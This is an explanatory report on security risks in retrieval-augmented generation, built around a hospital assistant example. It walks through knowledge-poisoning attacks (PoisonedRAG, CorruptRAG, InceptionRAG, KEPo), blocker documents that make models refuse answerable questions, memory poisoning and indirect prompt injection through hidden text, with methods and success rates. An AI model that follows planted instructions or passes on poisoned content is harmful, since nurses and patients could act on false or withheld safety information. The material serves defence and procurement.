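# Security risks in retrieval-augmented generation systems and the controls buyers can require

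## How a retrieval-augmented system works and who supplies each part

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up relevant text and gives it to a language model to use in its answer. On its own, a language model can draw only on its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, which contain no information about a company's internal files or yesterday's news. Retraining the model each time a document changes takes time and money, and customers who rent a model over the internet often cannot retrain it at all. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way to adapt a model to knowledge that its parameters lack.

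The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a text-generating model joined to a searchable copy of Wikipedia, cut into 21 million passages. The researchers considered this "human-writable" memory an advantage because editing the index updated the system without retraining.

An experiment in the same paper shows how much the answers depend on the index. The researchers built one index from a December 2016 copy of Wikipedia and another from a December 2018 copy, then asked one unchanged model who held 82 world leaders' posts that had changed hands in between. The model correctly named 70% of the 2016 office-holders with the 2016 index and 68% of the 2018 office-holders with the 2018 index. When the index and the year did not match, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other. The model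 was tiny by present standards, and newer ones store far more knowledge in their parameters, so the size of the effect will differ. Changing the index can still change the answers, though, and attackers can exploit this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that they need not touch the model or the prompt that the user sees.

### A hospital buys an assistant

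A hospital group, for example, might buy an assistant for its staff. Nurses, porters and pharmacists type in questions, and the assistant answers them using the group's policies, equipment suppliers' manuals and public web pages.

Similar products are on the market. Microsoft (2026) says its Dragon Copilot, an assistant for clinicians, draws on ready-made clinical content with citations, patient data, and organisational content such as policies and schedules. It can also fetch information from the web when needed. Microsoft counts more than 100,000 clinicians as users, a figure that the trade publication TechTarget (2026) repeats.

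The hospital's three kinds of source differ in who can write to them. Only staff with editing rights can change a policy, and the hospital can normally find out who did. The manufacturer writes each manual and revises it on its own schedule. The hospital can choose which revision to load but can't change the wording. Whoever runs a public website controls its pages, and on a wiki or forum any visitor may be able to add to them. The hospital has no contract with the site's owner or contributors and usually gets no notice when a page changes.

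### From document to index

Suppose the group's policy office issues a document on moving patients who are on an infusion pump, a device that delivers a drug at a set rate. Before anyone can ask the assistant about the document, it goes through ingestion, in which the system accepts, cleans, splits and indexes it. Someone uploads the file, or a program collects it from a shared folder. Software then extracts the text and discards page headers and layout.

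The software then splits the text into chunks, short pieces that the system stores and retrieves as units. The simplest method cuts at a fixed length. *Cardiology knowledge assessment of retrieval-augmented open versus proprietary large language models* describes a medical system with typical settings. It used 123 textbooks, guidelines and consensus documents, split into chunks of at most 500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) with an overlap of 20%. With these settings, neighbouring full-size chunks share 100 tokens, and a 10,000-token manual yields 25 chunks. Chunks overlap because cutting at a fixed length can separate related passages. The rule about pumps can end up in one chunk and the exception for newborns in the next, and the system may later retrieve the rule without the exception. Other methods cut at natural boundaries, but Tang and colleagues note that finding these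 usually requires an extra pass of a model over the whole collection.

Some systems also use a model at this stage to write questions that each document might answer, or summaries of groups of chunks. The system indexes this text too, so the store contains sentences that nobody at the hospital wrote.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, so that texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings. Who runs this step affects confidentiality. *Securing RAG* (Ammann, Ott and colleagues, 2025) points out that the entire collection passes through the embedding step, whereas the language model later receives only the few chunks that match a question. An outside embedding service therefore handles every document the hospital loads. The hospital can instead run the embedding model on its own machines if it has the computing power.

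The chunks and their embeddings go into an index built for fast search. The document store is the collection the system searches, including its index and any copies made from the original documents. The pump policy now exists as a file in a shared folder, extracted text, a set of chunks and a set of embeddings. Correcting the file does not update the other three until ingestion runs again.

### How a question finds its chunks

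A nurse asks how long an infusion pump can run on battery while a patient moves between wards. The system converts the question into an embedding with the same model (or a matched one), and the retriever, the component that selects the k chunks that best match a question, compares it with the embeddings in the store. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For a question embedding q and a chunk embedding d,

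cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q · d is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖q‖ is the length of q, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. If q = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. Doubling d to (8, 6) leaves the similarity at 0.96 because only direction matters. Lewis and colleagues ranked passages by the numerator alone, the inner product q · d, which gives the same order when all the embeddings have equal length.

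With k set to 5, the system retrieves the five chunks that score highest against the nurse's question. At first, all five are genuine, with scores of 0.82, 0.79, 0.77, 0.74 and 0.71. Then the system indexes a new web page about pump batteries, and one of the page's chunks scores 0.80.

| Chunk | Source | Score | Rank before | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery running time | Supplier's manual | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |
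| New page on pump batteries | Public web page | 0.80 | not in store | 2 |
| Checks before a transfer | Hospital policy | 0.79 | 2 | 3 |
| Low-battery alarm | Supplier's manual | 0.77 | 3 | 4 |
| Equipment to bring on a transfer | Hospital policy | 0.74 | 4 | 5 |
| Older batteries run down sooner | Hospital policy | 0.71 | 5 | dropped |

The hospital's warning about older batteries is still in the store, but it is no longer among the chunks used to write the answer. The new chunk only had to score above 0.71 to displace it, even if it scored below the best match. The score measures how closely a chunk resembles the question and ignores its truth, its date and its author's standing. Attackers can exploit this through knowledge poisoning, which means planting documents so that the system gives the answers they want.

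A larger k would have kept the warning in. Fetching more documents can make it more likely that the results include relevant evidence. On a fact-checking task, Lewis and colleagues found that the top-ranked document came from an article human annotators had marked as evidence in 71% of cases, while the top ten included such an article in 90%. But longer contexts cost more to process, and language models tend to make poor use of material in the middle of a long text. A large k also leaves more room for irrelevant or hostile chunks.

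Many systems use more than embeddings to find documents. Tang and colleagues describe hybrid search, which adds an older method that matches exact words and then merges the two rankings, as a robust default. Exact matching is often safer for identifiers and proper names. For example, a technician who searches for a pump's part number needs a chunk containing that number, not one about a similar pump. With merged rankings, a document's wording as well as its meaning affects whether the system retrieves it.

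### From chunks to a cited answer

The first search is designed to be fast and returns many candidate chunks. A second, slower model called a reranker can then reorder them before they reach the language model. The hospital's system might fetch fifty chunks and keep the best five after reranking. This improves precision, but a standard reranker still orders chunks by relevance to the question, so a false chunk that is directly on topic may rank highly at both stages. Before passing a chunk to the language model, a system that holds restricted documents also needs to check whether the person asking is allowed to see it.

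Software then assembles the context, which is all the text given to the language model for one answer. It normally includes standing instructions from the firm that built the assistant, the nurse's question, the selected chunks and perhaps earlier turns of the conversation. The study *Optimizing theranostics chatbots with context-augmented large language models*, which tested RAG on 197 research papers in nuclear medicine, describes the usual arrangement, in which the question and the selected documents go into a single prompt. In the hospital's prompt, a paragraph from the policy office can appear beside one from a stranger's web page. Only labels added by the software or the model's training can give one more authority than the other.

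The model generates an answer from this context, and the assistant attaches citations, typically the names of the documents or links to them. The cited document is often the reason for the answer, as staff will assume, but Tang and colleagues caution that the citation may only supply a source for something the model had already learned in training. The model's parameters do contribute to answers. On one set of real search questions, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of those for which no retrieved document contained the answer. Showing that a passage caused an answer takes an experiment, such as removing the passage or replacing it with a contradictory one and seeing whether the answer changes. The nurse can make a simpler check by opening the cited policy and seeing whether it supports the answer.

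### Repeated search, connectors and memory

The sequence described so far runs once per question, as it still does in many systems in 2026. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this one-shot retrieval from agentic retrieval, in which the model's output determines whether to search, what query to use, and when to stop. The extra searches take time; in one system that Tang and colleagues cite, answering a question took 0.35 seconds without retrieval, 3.08 seconds with a single retrieval, and 27.18 seconds with several rounds.

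When an assistant searches more than once, text from the first round shapes the query for the second, so one page can affect which other pages the assistant fetches as well as the wording of the final answer. In the agentic systems that Tang and colleagues examined, however, people assembled the collection beforehand and the agent did not alter it, so whoever ran ingestion controlled what the agent could find.

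Connectors, which let the assistant read from live systems such as a file share or a chat service, weaken that control. In one Microsoft example, a clinician asks who is on call for nephrology, and the assistant finds the most recent shift spreadsheet on the hospital's SharePoint, a file-sharing service. In another, the assistant searches a named doctor's chat messages for information about dialysis centres near a patient's destination. Connectors are convenient because nobody has to load anything, but any employee who can save a file or post a message where the connector reads can add to what the assistant reads, often without anyone reviewing the text first.

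Some assistants also keep a memory, a store of notes from earlier conversations that they search later. *MemRetriever* (2026) presents a component that searches such a memory in several steps and passes the evidence to a separate model that writes the answer. According to the paper, the component could also search an ordinary document store. Xu and colleagues likewise treat memories and document collections as equivalent for security purposes. In practice, though, a memory gains new entries through use, so the people who talk to the assistant add to its contents.

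### Who supplies and controls each part

The hospital buys one assistant, but several firms usually supply its parts. In the cardiology system, for example, Amazon provided the retrieval service, the embedding model and the search store. The content came from textbooks and two professional societies, one American and one European, and the research team tried several language models with these components.

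Published frameworks divide the parties differently. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, calls anyone who creates or adapts a model or system a "developer". The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), separates the model provider from the application developer and counts firms that add RAG to an existing model as application developers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* has an "orchestrated service provider", which integrates and governs models for business customers. Separating the model provider from the application developer is useful for retrieval because the integrator, which joins the model, document store and retriever into the delivered product, sets the chunk size, the value of k and the list of sources without altering the model.

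The table sets out five roles. The matches with the two frameworks are approximate.

| Role | Supplies | Can change | In the hospital example | CoSAI term | ETSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The language model | How the model responds to the text in its context | An AI laboratory | Model provider | Developer |
| Integrator | The working assistant, including ingestion, retriever and reranker | Chunk size, k, connected sources, layout of the context | The software firm that wins the tender | Application developer | Developer; also system operator if it runs the service |
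| Store operator | Hosting for the document store, sometimes embedding as well | Stored chunks, embeddings and technical access to them | A cloud company | AI platform provider | Data custodian |
| Content owner | The documents | Wording, and when revisions appear | The policy office, the pump manufacturer, web publishers | Data provider | Data custodian |
| Buyer | Requirements, user accounts and part of the content | Which sources are acceptable and who may use the assistant | The hospital group | AI system governance (staff: AI system users) | System operator (staff: end-users) |

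ETSI states that one firm may fill several roles, and the hospital already fills two, as the buyer and the owner of the policies. A large technology company could supply everything except the documents. The division of responsibility also depends on what the hospital buys. For a finished application, CoSAI assigns application design and safety systems to the provider, while the customer keeps data governance and data classification. If the hospital instead rents a platform and builds the assistant itself, it becomes the integrator and takes on application design, safety systems and the security of the integration. The platform company still supplies models, computing and tools, so a buyer could easily overestimate how much responsibility stays with the supplier.

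CoSAI recommends exactly one accountable party for each component. This is workable for the model, the retriever and the store, but less so for public web pages. Their publishers fit the definition of content owner, but they have not agreed to anything, and most do not know that the assistant reads their pages. The hospital can hold accountable only the party that chose to include a page. That party is whoever drew up the list of sources, which may be the integrator or the hospital itself.

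## Poisoned documents

Knowledge poisoning means adding or altering documents in the store to make the system give answers an attacker wants. An attacker who wants nurses to believe that an infusion pump's four-hour battery lasts eight hours needs only a false page in the store, as long as the retriever selects it and the model repeats it.

Poisoning a model's training data is a different attack, in which the attacker plants examples in the text the model learns from and the damage ends up in the parameters. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) point out in *PoisonedRAG* that this is difficult when the model comes from a large company such as Google or Meta. A poisoned document works as soon as ingestion has run, and it affects only the questions that retrieve it. It is also easier to undo, because the hospital can delete the document along with its chunks, embeddings and summaries, whereas removing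 poison from parameters usually requires more training. A few attacks combine the two. Xu and colleagues list one that tampers with the retriever's training so that a trigger in the question makes it retrieve the attacker's text.

### Two borderline documents

Suppose the pump manufacturer's manual gives a running time measured on new batteries. Its writer believes the figure, which also makes the pump look good. Wards use older batteries, so the assistant's answers overstate the running time. This is a retrieval error, which means a failure to supply the right text, whether or not anyone intended it. It isn't poisoning, because nobody wrote the manual to steer the assistant.

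The case changes if the manufacturer's marketing staff rewrite the manual so that assistants will favour its products. Companies already do something similar on the web, called "generative engine optimization", by shaping content so that AI systems are more likely to retrieve and cite it. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, treat it as a commercial motive for manipulation. Whether a truthful but slanted manual counts as poisoning depends on whether the hospital regards its supplier as an attacker, which the definition leaves open. A buyer who objects to such rewriting should prohibit it explicitly.

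An insider's edit is a clearer case. To hide a shortage of spare batteries, a member of the policy office deletes the rule that staff must check the battery before a transfer. The account has editing rights and the file is in its usual folder, but the edit is poisoning because the definition depends on the editor's purpose, not on permission. Zou and colleagues also count insiders among the possible attackers. It would make little difference if the employee meant to mislead only human readers, because the assistant would still pass on the altered policy.

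A reader given only the manual and the altered policy could not tell which was poisoned. They differ in who changed the text and why, and a chunk doesn't include that information unless the system recorded it during ingestion.

### The conditions for a successful attack

Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that a poisoned passage has to meet. Let q be the question, D the genuine chunks in the store and P the poisoned ones. R_k(q, D ∪ P) stands for the k chunks that the retriever selects from both together. The retrieval condition for a poisoned passage p is

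p ∈ R_k(q, D ∪ P)

The poisoned passage must rank in the top k for the question. If there is only one, it must score higher than the k-th best genuine chunk.

Now let M(q, C) be the model's answer to q when its context contains the chunks C, and let a* be the answer the attacker wants. The generation condition is

M(q, {p}) = a*

The model must give the attacker's answer when it reads the passage on its own. Zou and colleagues reason that a passage able to do this alone is more likely to do it among other texts. That is a guide for writing the passage and no guarantee of success, which requires the attacker's answer from the full set of retrieved chunks:

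M(q, R_k(q, D ∪ P)) = a*

The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions for which this last equation holds.

In the earlier top-5 example, the new web page on pump batteries ranked second with a score of 0.80, so it met the retrieval condition. Suppose the page gives a running time of eight hours and the supplier's manual gives four. A model given only this page would very probably answer "eight hours", so the page also meets the generation condition. But the real context also contains the manual's chunk, ranked first at 0.82, and three other genuine chunks, so the nurse might read "four", "eight" or a note that the sources disagree.

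The page has done some harm in any case by pushing the hospital's warning about older batteries out of the context. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures this displacement of genuine evidence separately from what the model does afterwards.

More pages would improve the attacker's chances. If five poisoned passages scored 0.80, the top five results would contain the manual's chunk and four poisoned ones, but if all five scored 0.83, the model would receive only poisoned text.

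### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues built their attack, also called PoisonedRAG, on that last arrangement. Each poisoned passage has two parts, one for each condition. To meet the generation condition, the attacker has GPT-4 write about 30 words of plausible prose supporting the false answer. The attacker then checks whether a model that reads only this text gives the false answer, and asks for another version if it doesn't. This took one to three attempts on average. To meet the retrieval condition, the attacker puts the question in front of the prose, because no text is more similar to the question than the question itself.

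This version is "black-box", meaning the attacker cannot inspect the retriever. In a "white-box" version, the attacker knows the retriever's parameters and uses them to tune the first part, but this helped little.

The researchers tested the attack on three public collections that most later studies also use. Natural Questions (2,681,468 texts) and HotpotQA (5,233,329 texts) draw on Wikipedia, and MS-MARCO (8,841,823 texts) draws on web pages. For each collection, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and added five poisoned passages per question, with k set to 5. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97% of the Natural Questions targets, 99% of the HotpotQA targets and 91% of the MS-MARCO targets. Across eight models, success rates ranged from 88% to 99%.

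The model receives only the five chunks that the retriever selects, so five poisoned passages can fill its context even in a store of 2.7 million texts. On average, poisoned passages took 96%, 100% and 89% of those places in the three collections. The experiment shows how easily an attacker can take over the context for a known question. It provides much less evidence about what a model does when true and false passages appear together.

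Two of the comparison tests show why the attack needs both parts. Passages that contained only the question nearly filled the top five results, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 2% to 6% of the time. Passages that contained only the false prose succeeded on every HotpotQA question, but on only 69% of questions from Natural Questions and 57% from MS-MARCO, where the retriever missed many of the passages.

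Retrieving more passages weakens the attack but does not stop it. Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, repeated the attack with 50 retrieved passages, of which the five poisoned ones made up at most a tenth. It still succeeded against GPT-3.5-turbo on 67%, 87% and 64% of questions in the three collections. A hospital that raised the number of retrieved passages from 5 to 50 would therefore still be vulnerable.

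### Attacks with one or two passages

Planting five passages for every question takes effort and may attract attention. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore allowed the attacker only one. Under this limit, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 52% to 83% of questions, depending on the collection and on which of four GPT models answered. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, the retriever found 99% of the poisoned passages, but the model gave the attacker's answer only 52% of the time because it now had genuine text to compare with the poisoned passage.

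Their own attack, CorruptRAG, counters the genuine text with a single passage that describes the correct answer as outdated and the false answer as the latest finding. It relies on language models' tendency to favour information that looks recent. On the same four models, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of questions, and the rate barely changed when the researchers increased the number of retrieved texts from 5 to 30.

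The attacker must know the correct answer to dismiss it, but can usually find it by asking the system. A hospital would have trouble screening for this kind of passage, because genuine policies also contain notices that they replace earlier ones. An assistant that ignored these notices would keep quoting withdrawn guidance.

*ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a single document to present a false answer as an update. The document states the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it and names several authorities that supposedly endorse the new one. The attack succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions with four small models of 4 to 8 billion parameters.

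The upper end of that range deserves caution. For Natural Questions, the researchers indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages and then added 100 poisoned ones, so nearly half the store was poisoned. The MS-MARCO test used 9,139 genuine passages, which is closer to a real store, though still small. In that test, a poisoned document reached the top five for 66% of questions, and the attack succeeded on 61% to 63%. Most of the attack's failures probably came from retrieval, since the model usually followed a poisoned document when one was retrieved.

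*InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a stealthier method, which splits the falsehood between two documents so that each looks harmless on its own. In the hospital, one page might say that pump B runs for eight hours on battery, and another that pumps A and B have the same running time. A model that reads both will infer that pump A runs for eight hours. Someone reviewing documents about pump A might never open the page about pump B.

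The researchers retrieved ten passages per question, at least eight of them genuine. The attack succeeded on 83% to 90% of questions with Gemini 2.0 Flash. With Llama-2-7B, a much smaller and older model, the rate was 46% on Natural Questions. The researchers attribute the gap to reasoning ability, since a weak model often fails to connect the two poisoned passages. If they are right, buying a more capable model will not help against this attack and may make it more likely to succeed.

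The high rates also depend on tuned endings that the attacker adds to both passages. Without them, success with Gemini fell to between 40% and 66%. Some endings imitate system labels or instructions, so the full attack looks less innocent than the two-page example and partly overlaps with hidden commands. The attacker tunes the endings by submitting the question with the draft passages and observing the answer, using at most 25 trials per question. The attacker adds nothing to the store until the final version is ready.

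Several of these studies ran PoisonedRAG for comparison, which makes it possible to see how far one attack's success rate depends on the set-up.

| Tested by | Poisoned passages per question | k | Language models | Success rate of PoisonedRAG (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | 5 | 5 | Eight, including PaLM 2 and GPT-4 | 88–99% |
| Bin Munir and colleagues | 5 | 50 | GPT-3.5-turbo | 64–87% |
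| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Four GPT models | 52–83% |
| Zhang, Zhang and colleagues | 2 | 10 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32–76% |
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 5 | Four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters | 22–46% |

The rows differ in several ways, including how the researchers judged success, so they don't isolate the effect of any single setting. They do show that a figure such as 97% describes an attack on a particular configuration. Attack success rates also tend to fall once a system adds chunking and reranking. A supplier who quotes a success rate, high or low, should be able to say how many poisoned passages the test used, how many chunks the model read and how large the store was.

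### Stores organised as graphs

Some systems convert their documents into a graph in advance. A language model extracts entities, such as a pump and its battery, and the relations between them. The software then groups closely connected entities into communities and summarises each community. When a user asks a question, the system retrieves parts of this graph, so the answering model may never receive the original passage.

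This conversion gives some protection against attacks designed for ordinary stores. *KEPo* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that a repeated question contains no complete fact for the software to extract, and that an isolated false claim ends up in a small cluster that ranks poorly. In the paper's tests on GraphRAG, the best-known system of this type, PoisonedRAG succeeded on average on 40.1% of questions when the system searched for individual entities and relations ("local search") and on 10.7% when it searched by community summaries ("global search"). The same attack succeeded on about 80% of questions on an ordinary store.

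KEPo, their own attack, gets around the conversion with a text that starts from a genuine fact, adds a dated series of made-up developments and ends with the false claim presented as current. Because the text begins with real entities, the software attaches it to the part of the graph that genuine questions retrieve. Average success rose to 72.2% for local search and 31.7% for global search. On a set of medical questions, KEPo reached 63.2% with local search, compared with 15.2% for PoisonedRAG.

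The researchers also tried versions of Gemini, Claude, Qwen and Llama as the answering model in LightRAG, a lighter graph system, and the results changed by only a few points on most question sets. A graph's protection therefore depends largely on the attacker not knowing about it. Global search resisted the attacks better, probably because one short text has little effect on the summary of a large community, but it suits broad questions more than a nurse's question about one pump.

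### Passages that make the system refuse

An attacker may plant a document to stop the system from answering a question, rather than to make it give a false answer. For example, a business might want to keep bad reviews out of an AI-written summary, or an employee might want to hide customers' complaints. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) calls this attack "jamming" and the planted document a "blocker" document.

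A blocker, like a PoisonedRAG passage, begins with the question so that the retriever will select it. The rest is a string of 50 tokens. The attacker starts with meaningless characters, then repeatedly changes one token, asks the system the question again and keeps whichever change brings the answer closest to a target refusal. That refusal might be a statement that the documents contain too little information, or that an answer would be harmful or misleading.

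A single blocker document among five retrieved texts stopped the system from answering between 28% and 73% of the questions it had previously answered. The range covers six open models, two embedding models and the Natural Questions and MS-MARCO collections. The retriever selected the blocker for its target question more than 97% of the time and never for the other questions tested. The assistant would therefore still answer other questions normally, and a general check of its quality would probably miss the problem.

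Staff could easily overlook a refusal too, because language models often decline to answer for ordinary reasons and a refusal contains no claim that a nurse could compare with the manual. Shafran and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on an existing safety benchmark tended to be more vulnerable, which makes sense because the attack exploits a model's readiness to decline.

However, preparing a single blocker took an average of 160 rounds, each with 32 altered versions, or roughly 5,000 trial questions. The attacker must also be able to edit the document repeatedly and have the system index each version. A blocker tuned on one model stopped at most 19% of questions on another. In a trial with ten questions, blockers tuned directly against larger commercial models stopped three on GPT-4o-mini, three on Gemini 1.5 Flash and one on GPT-4o.

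A variant that takes less effort instructs the model to refuse. It often worked better on the Natural Questions dataset, but it is a form of hidden command. The researchers also had GPT-4 write blockers in normal prose, and these were much less effective in almost every test. A hospital could make the trial-and-error version impractical by limiting repeated questions and re-indexing its sources once a day, though a patient attacker could build a copy of the system and practise on that.

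### Who can write to the store

Almost all of these experiments start with the poison already in place. Lu and colleagues state that their tests don't cover whether an attacker could plant it in a real deployment. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov call the assumption that an attacker could do so often unrealistic for private or curated stores. Research nevertheless concentrates on this type of attack. Of the 64 attack papers that Xu and colleagues classified, 42 describe attacks that act mainly on the content before retrieval. A buyer first needs to know whether an attacker could write to the store. If none could, a 97% success rate has no practical meaning, but very few stores are that closed.

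Shared drives are among the easier places to write to, and some accept documents from outsiders as well as employees. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (2026) describes two attacks, each using a single document. Zenity Labs used a crafted document to make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office work, confidently state false facts. Noma Security used a shared Google Doc containing hidden instructions to extract private emails and documents through Google's Gemini search. The paper lists both as real-world incidents, but they were demonstrations by security researchers. They are good evidence that products on sale were vulnerable, but not that criminals had used the method.

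Fewer people can add documents to a supplier portal. An attacker would need a supplier's account or would have to be the supplier. None of the experiments above used such a portal, so its risk can only be inferred. The hospital will probably ingest whatever arrives there, because it knows the sender and expects new revisions. A false manual could reach every customer that loads it. Thousands of small edits to one file would look odd on a portal, but a single revision marking the old running time as outdated, in the style of CorruptRAG, would look routine.

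Access is easier still on the open web. Zou and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. It is less certain that moderators would leave the edits in place. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) reports a small test in which three volunteers with Wikipedia editing experience thought that 34% of PoisonedRAG passages would survive an initial review, compared with 78% of passages from the paper's own attack. Nobody tried to insert the passages into Wikipedia, and the test left out other obstacles, such as the editor's track record and later corrections by other users.

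An attacker who puts a page on the web must also get the assistant to retrieve it. A new page competes with millions of others, and its author can't predict which searches an assistant will run. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found a way around this in their study of deep-research agents, which run many web searches and write a report with citations. They put 176 questions on 11 topics to three such agents and recorded the pages retrieved. Pages with user-written content, on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, made up 17% to 23% of the total, and the same few recurred. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products. An attacker can therefore find out which pages recur for a topic and add a comment there, without knowing the user's question.

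To avoid altering the live web, the researchers intercepted the search results on their way to the agent and inserted the text themselves. They added as few as 13 words to one result's snippet. When the search engine returned the altered snippet, the agents mentioned the promoted product or business in 38% to 51% of reports. When the agents instead read a full Reddit thread in which at most 4% of the text was planted, the rate was still 30% to 53%.

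The hospital's assistant would be exposed in this way if it searched the whole web. If the hospital restricted it to named sites, the exposure would depend on whether any of them allowed comments or open editing. A professional society might host safe guideline pages and an unsafe discussion forum on the same domain.

An attacker can poison an assistant's memory through ordinary use. The survey by Xu and colleagues covers three attacks, AgentPoison, MemoryGraft and MINJA, that plant records in an agent's memory to influence what it later retrieves, plans or does. The effect can last from one session to the next, and how far it spreads depends on whether users share a memory. A false note typed by one nurse affects only that nurse if each has a separate memory, but if the whole ward shares one, anyone who can talk to the assistant can write to the store it uses to answer colleagues. Content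 from a poisoned web page could also enter the memory if the assistant saves a summary of what it has read, and that summary would remain after the page was removed.

Many of the experiments assume that attackers know the question in addition to having access. Knowing the question is less of an obstacle than it seems, because hospital staff ask many of the same questions every day and the exact wording matters little. When Zhang, Zhang and colleagues had a model rewrite each question in five ways, the retriever still found both of their poisoned passages in 99.9% of cases. In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 31 of 64 attack papers target questions or records that the attacker doesn't know in advance.

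### Cases outside the laboratory

All the success rates above come from experiments in which researchers controlled the store or intercepted the search results. There is less evidence of poisoning in actual use, and most of it comes from the open web. After an early version of their study became public, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov heard from several online communities that had been targets of content meant to manipulate AI answers. The communities changed their moderation practices in response.

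One of these communities was a Reddit forum about medical supplements. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers ran 460 questions about high-risk supplements through their test system in the laboratory. A single poisoned page could make the system's reports recommend a fake compound 10% of the time. The communities' accounts show that people tried to manipulate answers, but not how many answers they changed or whether anyone was harmed.

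Commercial promotion is probably more common than sabotage. Marketers claim in anecdotal reports and case studies that optimising content for AI systems has raised their clients' profits, though they have an interest in saying so. Some well-known failures involved no attacker. Google's AI Overviews once advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, based on an 11-year-old Reddit joke. The joke got into the answer the same way a poisoned comment would.

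These cases all involve public pages, and none is an outsider's attack on a company's or hospital's internal store. Such attacks may be rare, or organisations may fail to recognise them, because a poisoned answer looks like an ordinary mistake until someone traces it to its source chunk and asks who wrote that chunk.

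## Hidden instructions and manipulated outputs

Indirect prompt injection places instructions in a document so that the model follows them when the retriever selects that document. For example, an attacker could instruct the model to leave battery warnings out of its answers or to recommend a certain shop. Unlike a poisoned page, which gives the model false information such as the wrong running time for an infusion pump, an injected page can work without containing any false statements.

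The term prompt injection dates from 2022 and at first covered commands that users type to override a chatbot's standing instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the command is in a document that the system fetches when somebody else, such as a nurse, asks an ordinary question, so the attacker never needs to use the assistant. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of this attack in *Not what you've signed up for*. They tested it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, on a code-completion tool, and on their own applications, which could search the web, read and send email, and store notes.

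Their paper distinguishes passive delivery, where the text sits on a web page or in a file until a search retrieves it, from active delivery, where the attacker sends it to the victim, for instance by email. Human readers may never see the text. In the Bing Chat tests, the researchers put commands in comments in a page's source code, which browsers don't display, and the model followed them.

Some people already use hidden text for modest gains. Job applicants have put white text on a white background in their CVs to get a better rating from screening software. In 2025, hidden requests for AI reviewers to give a favourable review turned up in academic papers.

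### Where a statement becomes an instruction

Hospital policies contain many commands for staff. A policy might tell staff to check the battery before every transfer, and an assistant that quotes this to a nurse is working properly. A command is an injection if it is meant for the assistant and comes from someone with no right to direct the assistant, which can't be determined from grammar alone.

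A statement that a document replaces all earlier policies on moving patients is harder to classify. It describes which rules are in force, so the hospital could check it against its register of policies. It also works like a command, since any reader who accepts it will stop using the older policies. One way to distinguish a claim from a command is to ask whether the sentence could be true or false. The statement about replacement is a claim by this test, while a direction to disregard all other documents is a command and has an effect only if the assistant complies.

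By that test, the replacement claim is a statement. The assistant should rely on it and leave out the older policies if the policy office wrote it. If an outsider wrote it, the claim is false and the attack is knowledge poisoning of the kind CorruptRAG uses. As with an injection, the nurse may see an answer drawn only from the attacker's document.

A sentence can also make a claim and give an instruction at once, for example by announcing that the new policy replaces all others and that digital assistants must therefore answer only from it. A policy office might write this in good faith, because it has a legitimate interest in what the assistant quotes. The wording alone doesn't show whether the assistant should follow the instruction. Someone has to know who wrote the sentence and whether that person had the authority to direct the assistant.

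The distinction still matters to a buyer because a filter that looks for commands will tend to let the replacement claim through, and a check for factual errors will tend to let a command through. A supplier that promises protection against "prompt injection" is therefore promising little protection against false documents.

### Why models confuse the two

The model receives the whole context as a single stream of tokens and computes each word of its answer from all of it. Developers insert markers to show where each part, such as the question or a retrieved chunk, begins and ends. But the markers are also tokens, and nothing in the stream enforces the boundaries they mark. The model tends to follow them because it was trained to.

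Databases once had a similar weakness. In an attack called SQL injection, someone types a database command into a form field, such as the one for a surname, and a badly written program runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterized query, which sends the command and the user's text to the database separately. Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo, quoted in an article by the software-security firm ReversingLabs, says language models have no equivalent. Each defence therefore makes a successful attack less likely but does not rule it out.

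At a conference in June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" of generative AI's architecture (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's generative AI project, told ReversingLabs that three years earlier prompt injection had seemed comparable to SQL injection, something careful developers could largely avoid, and that this proved wrong.

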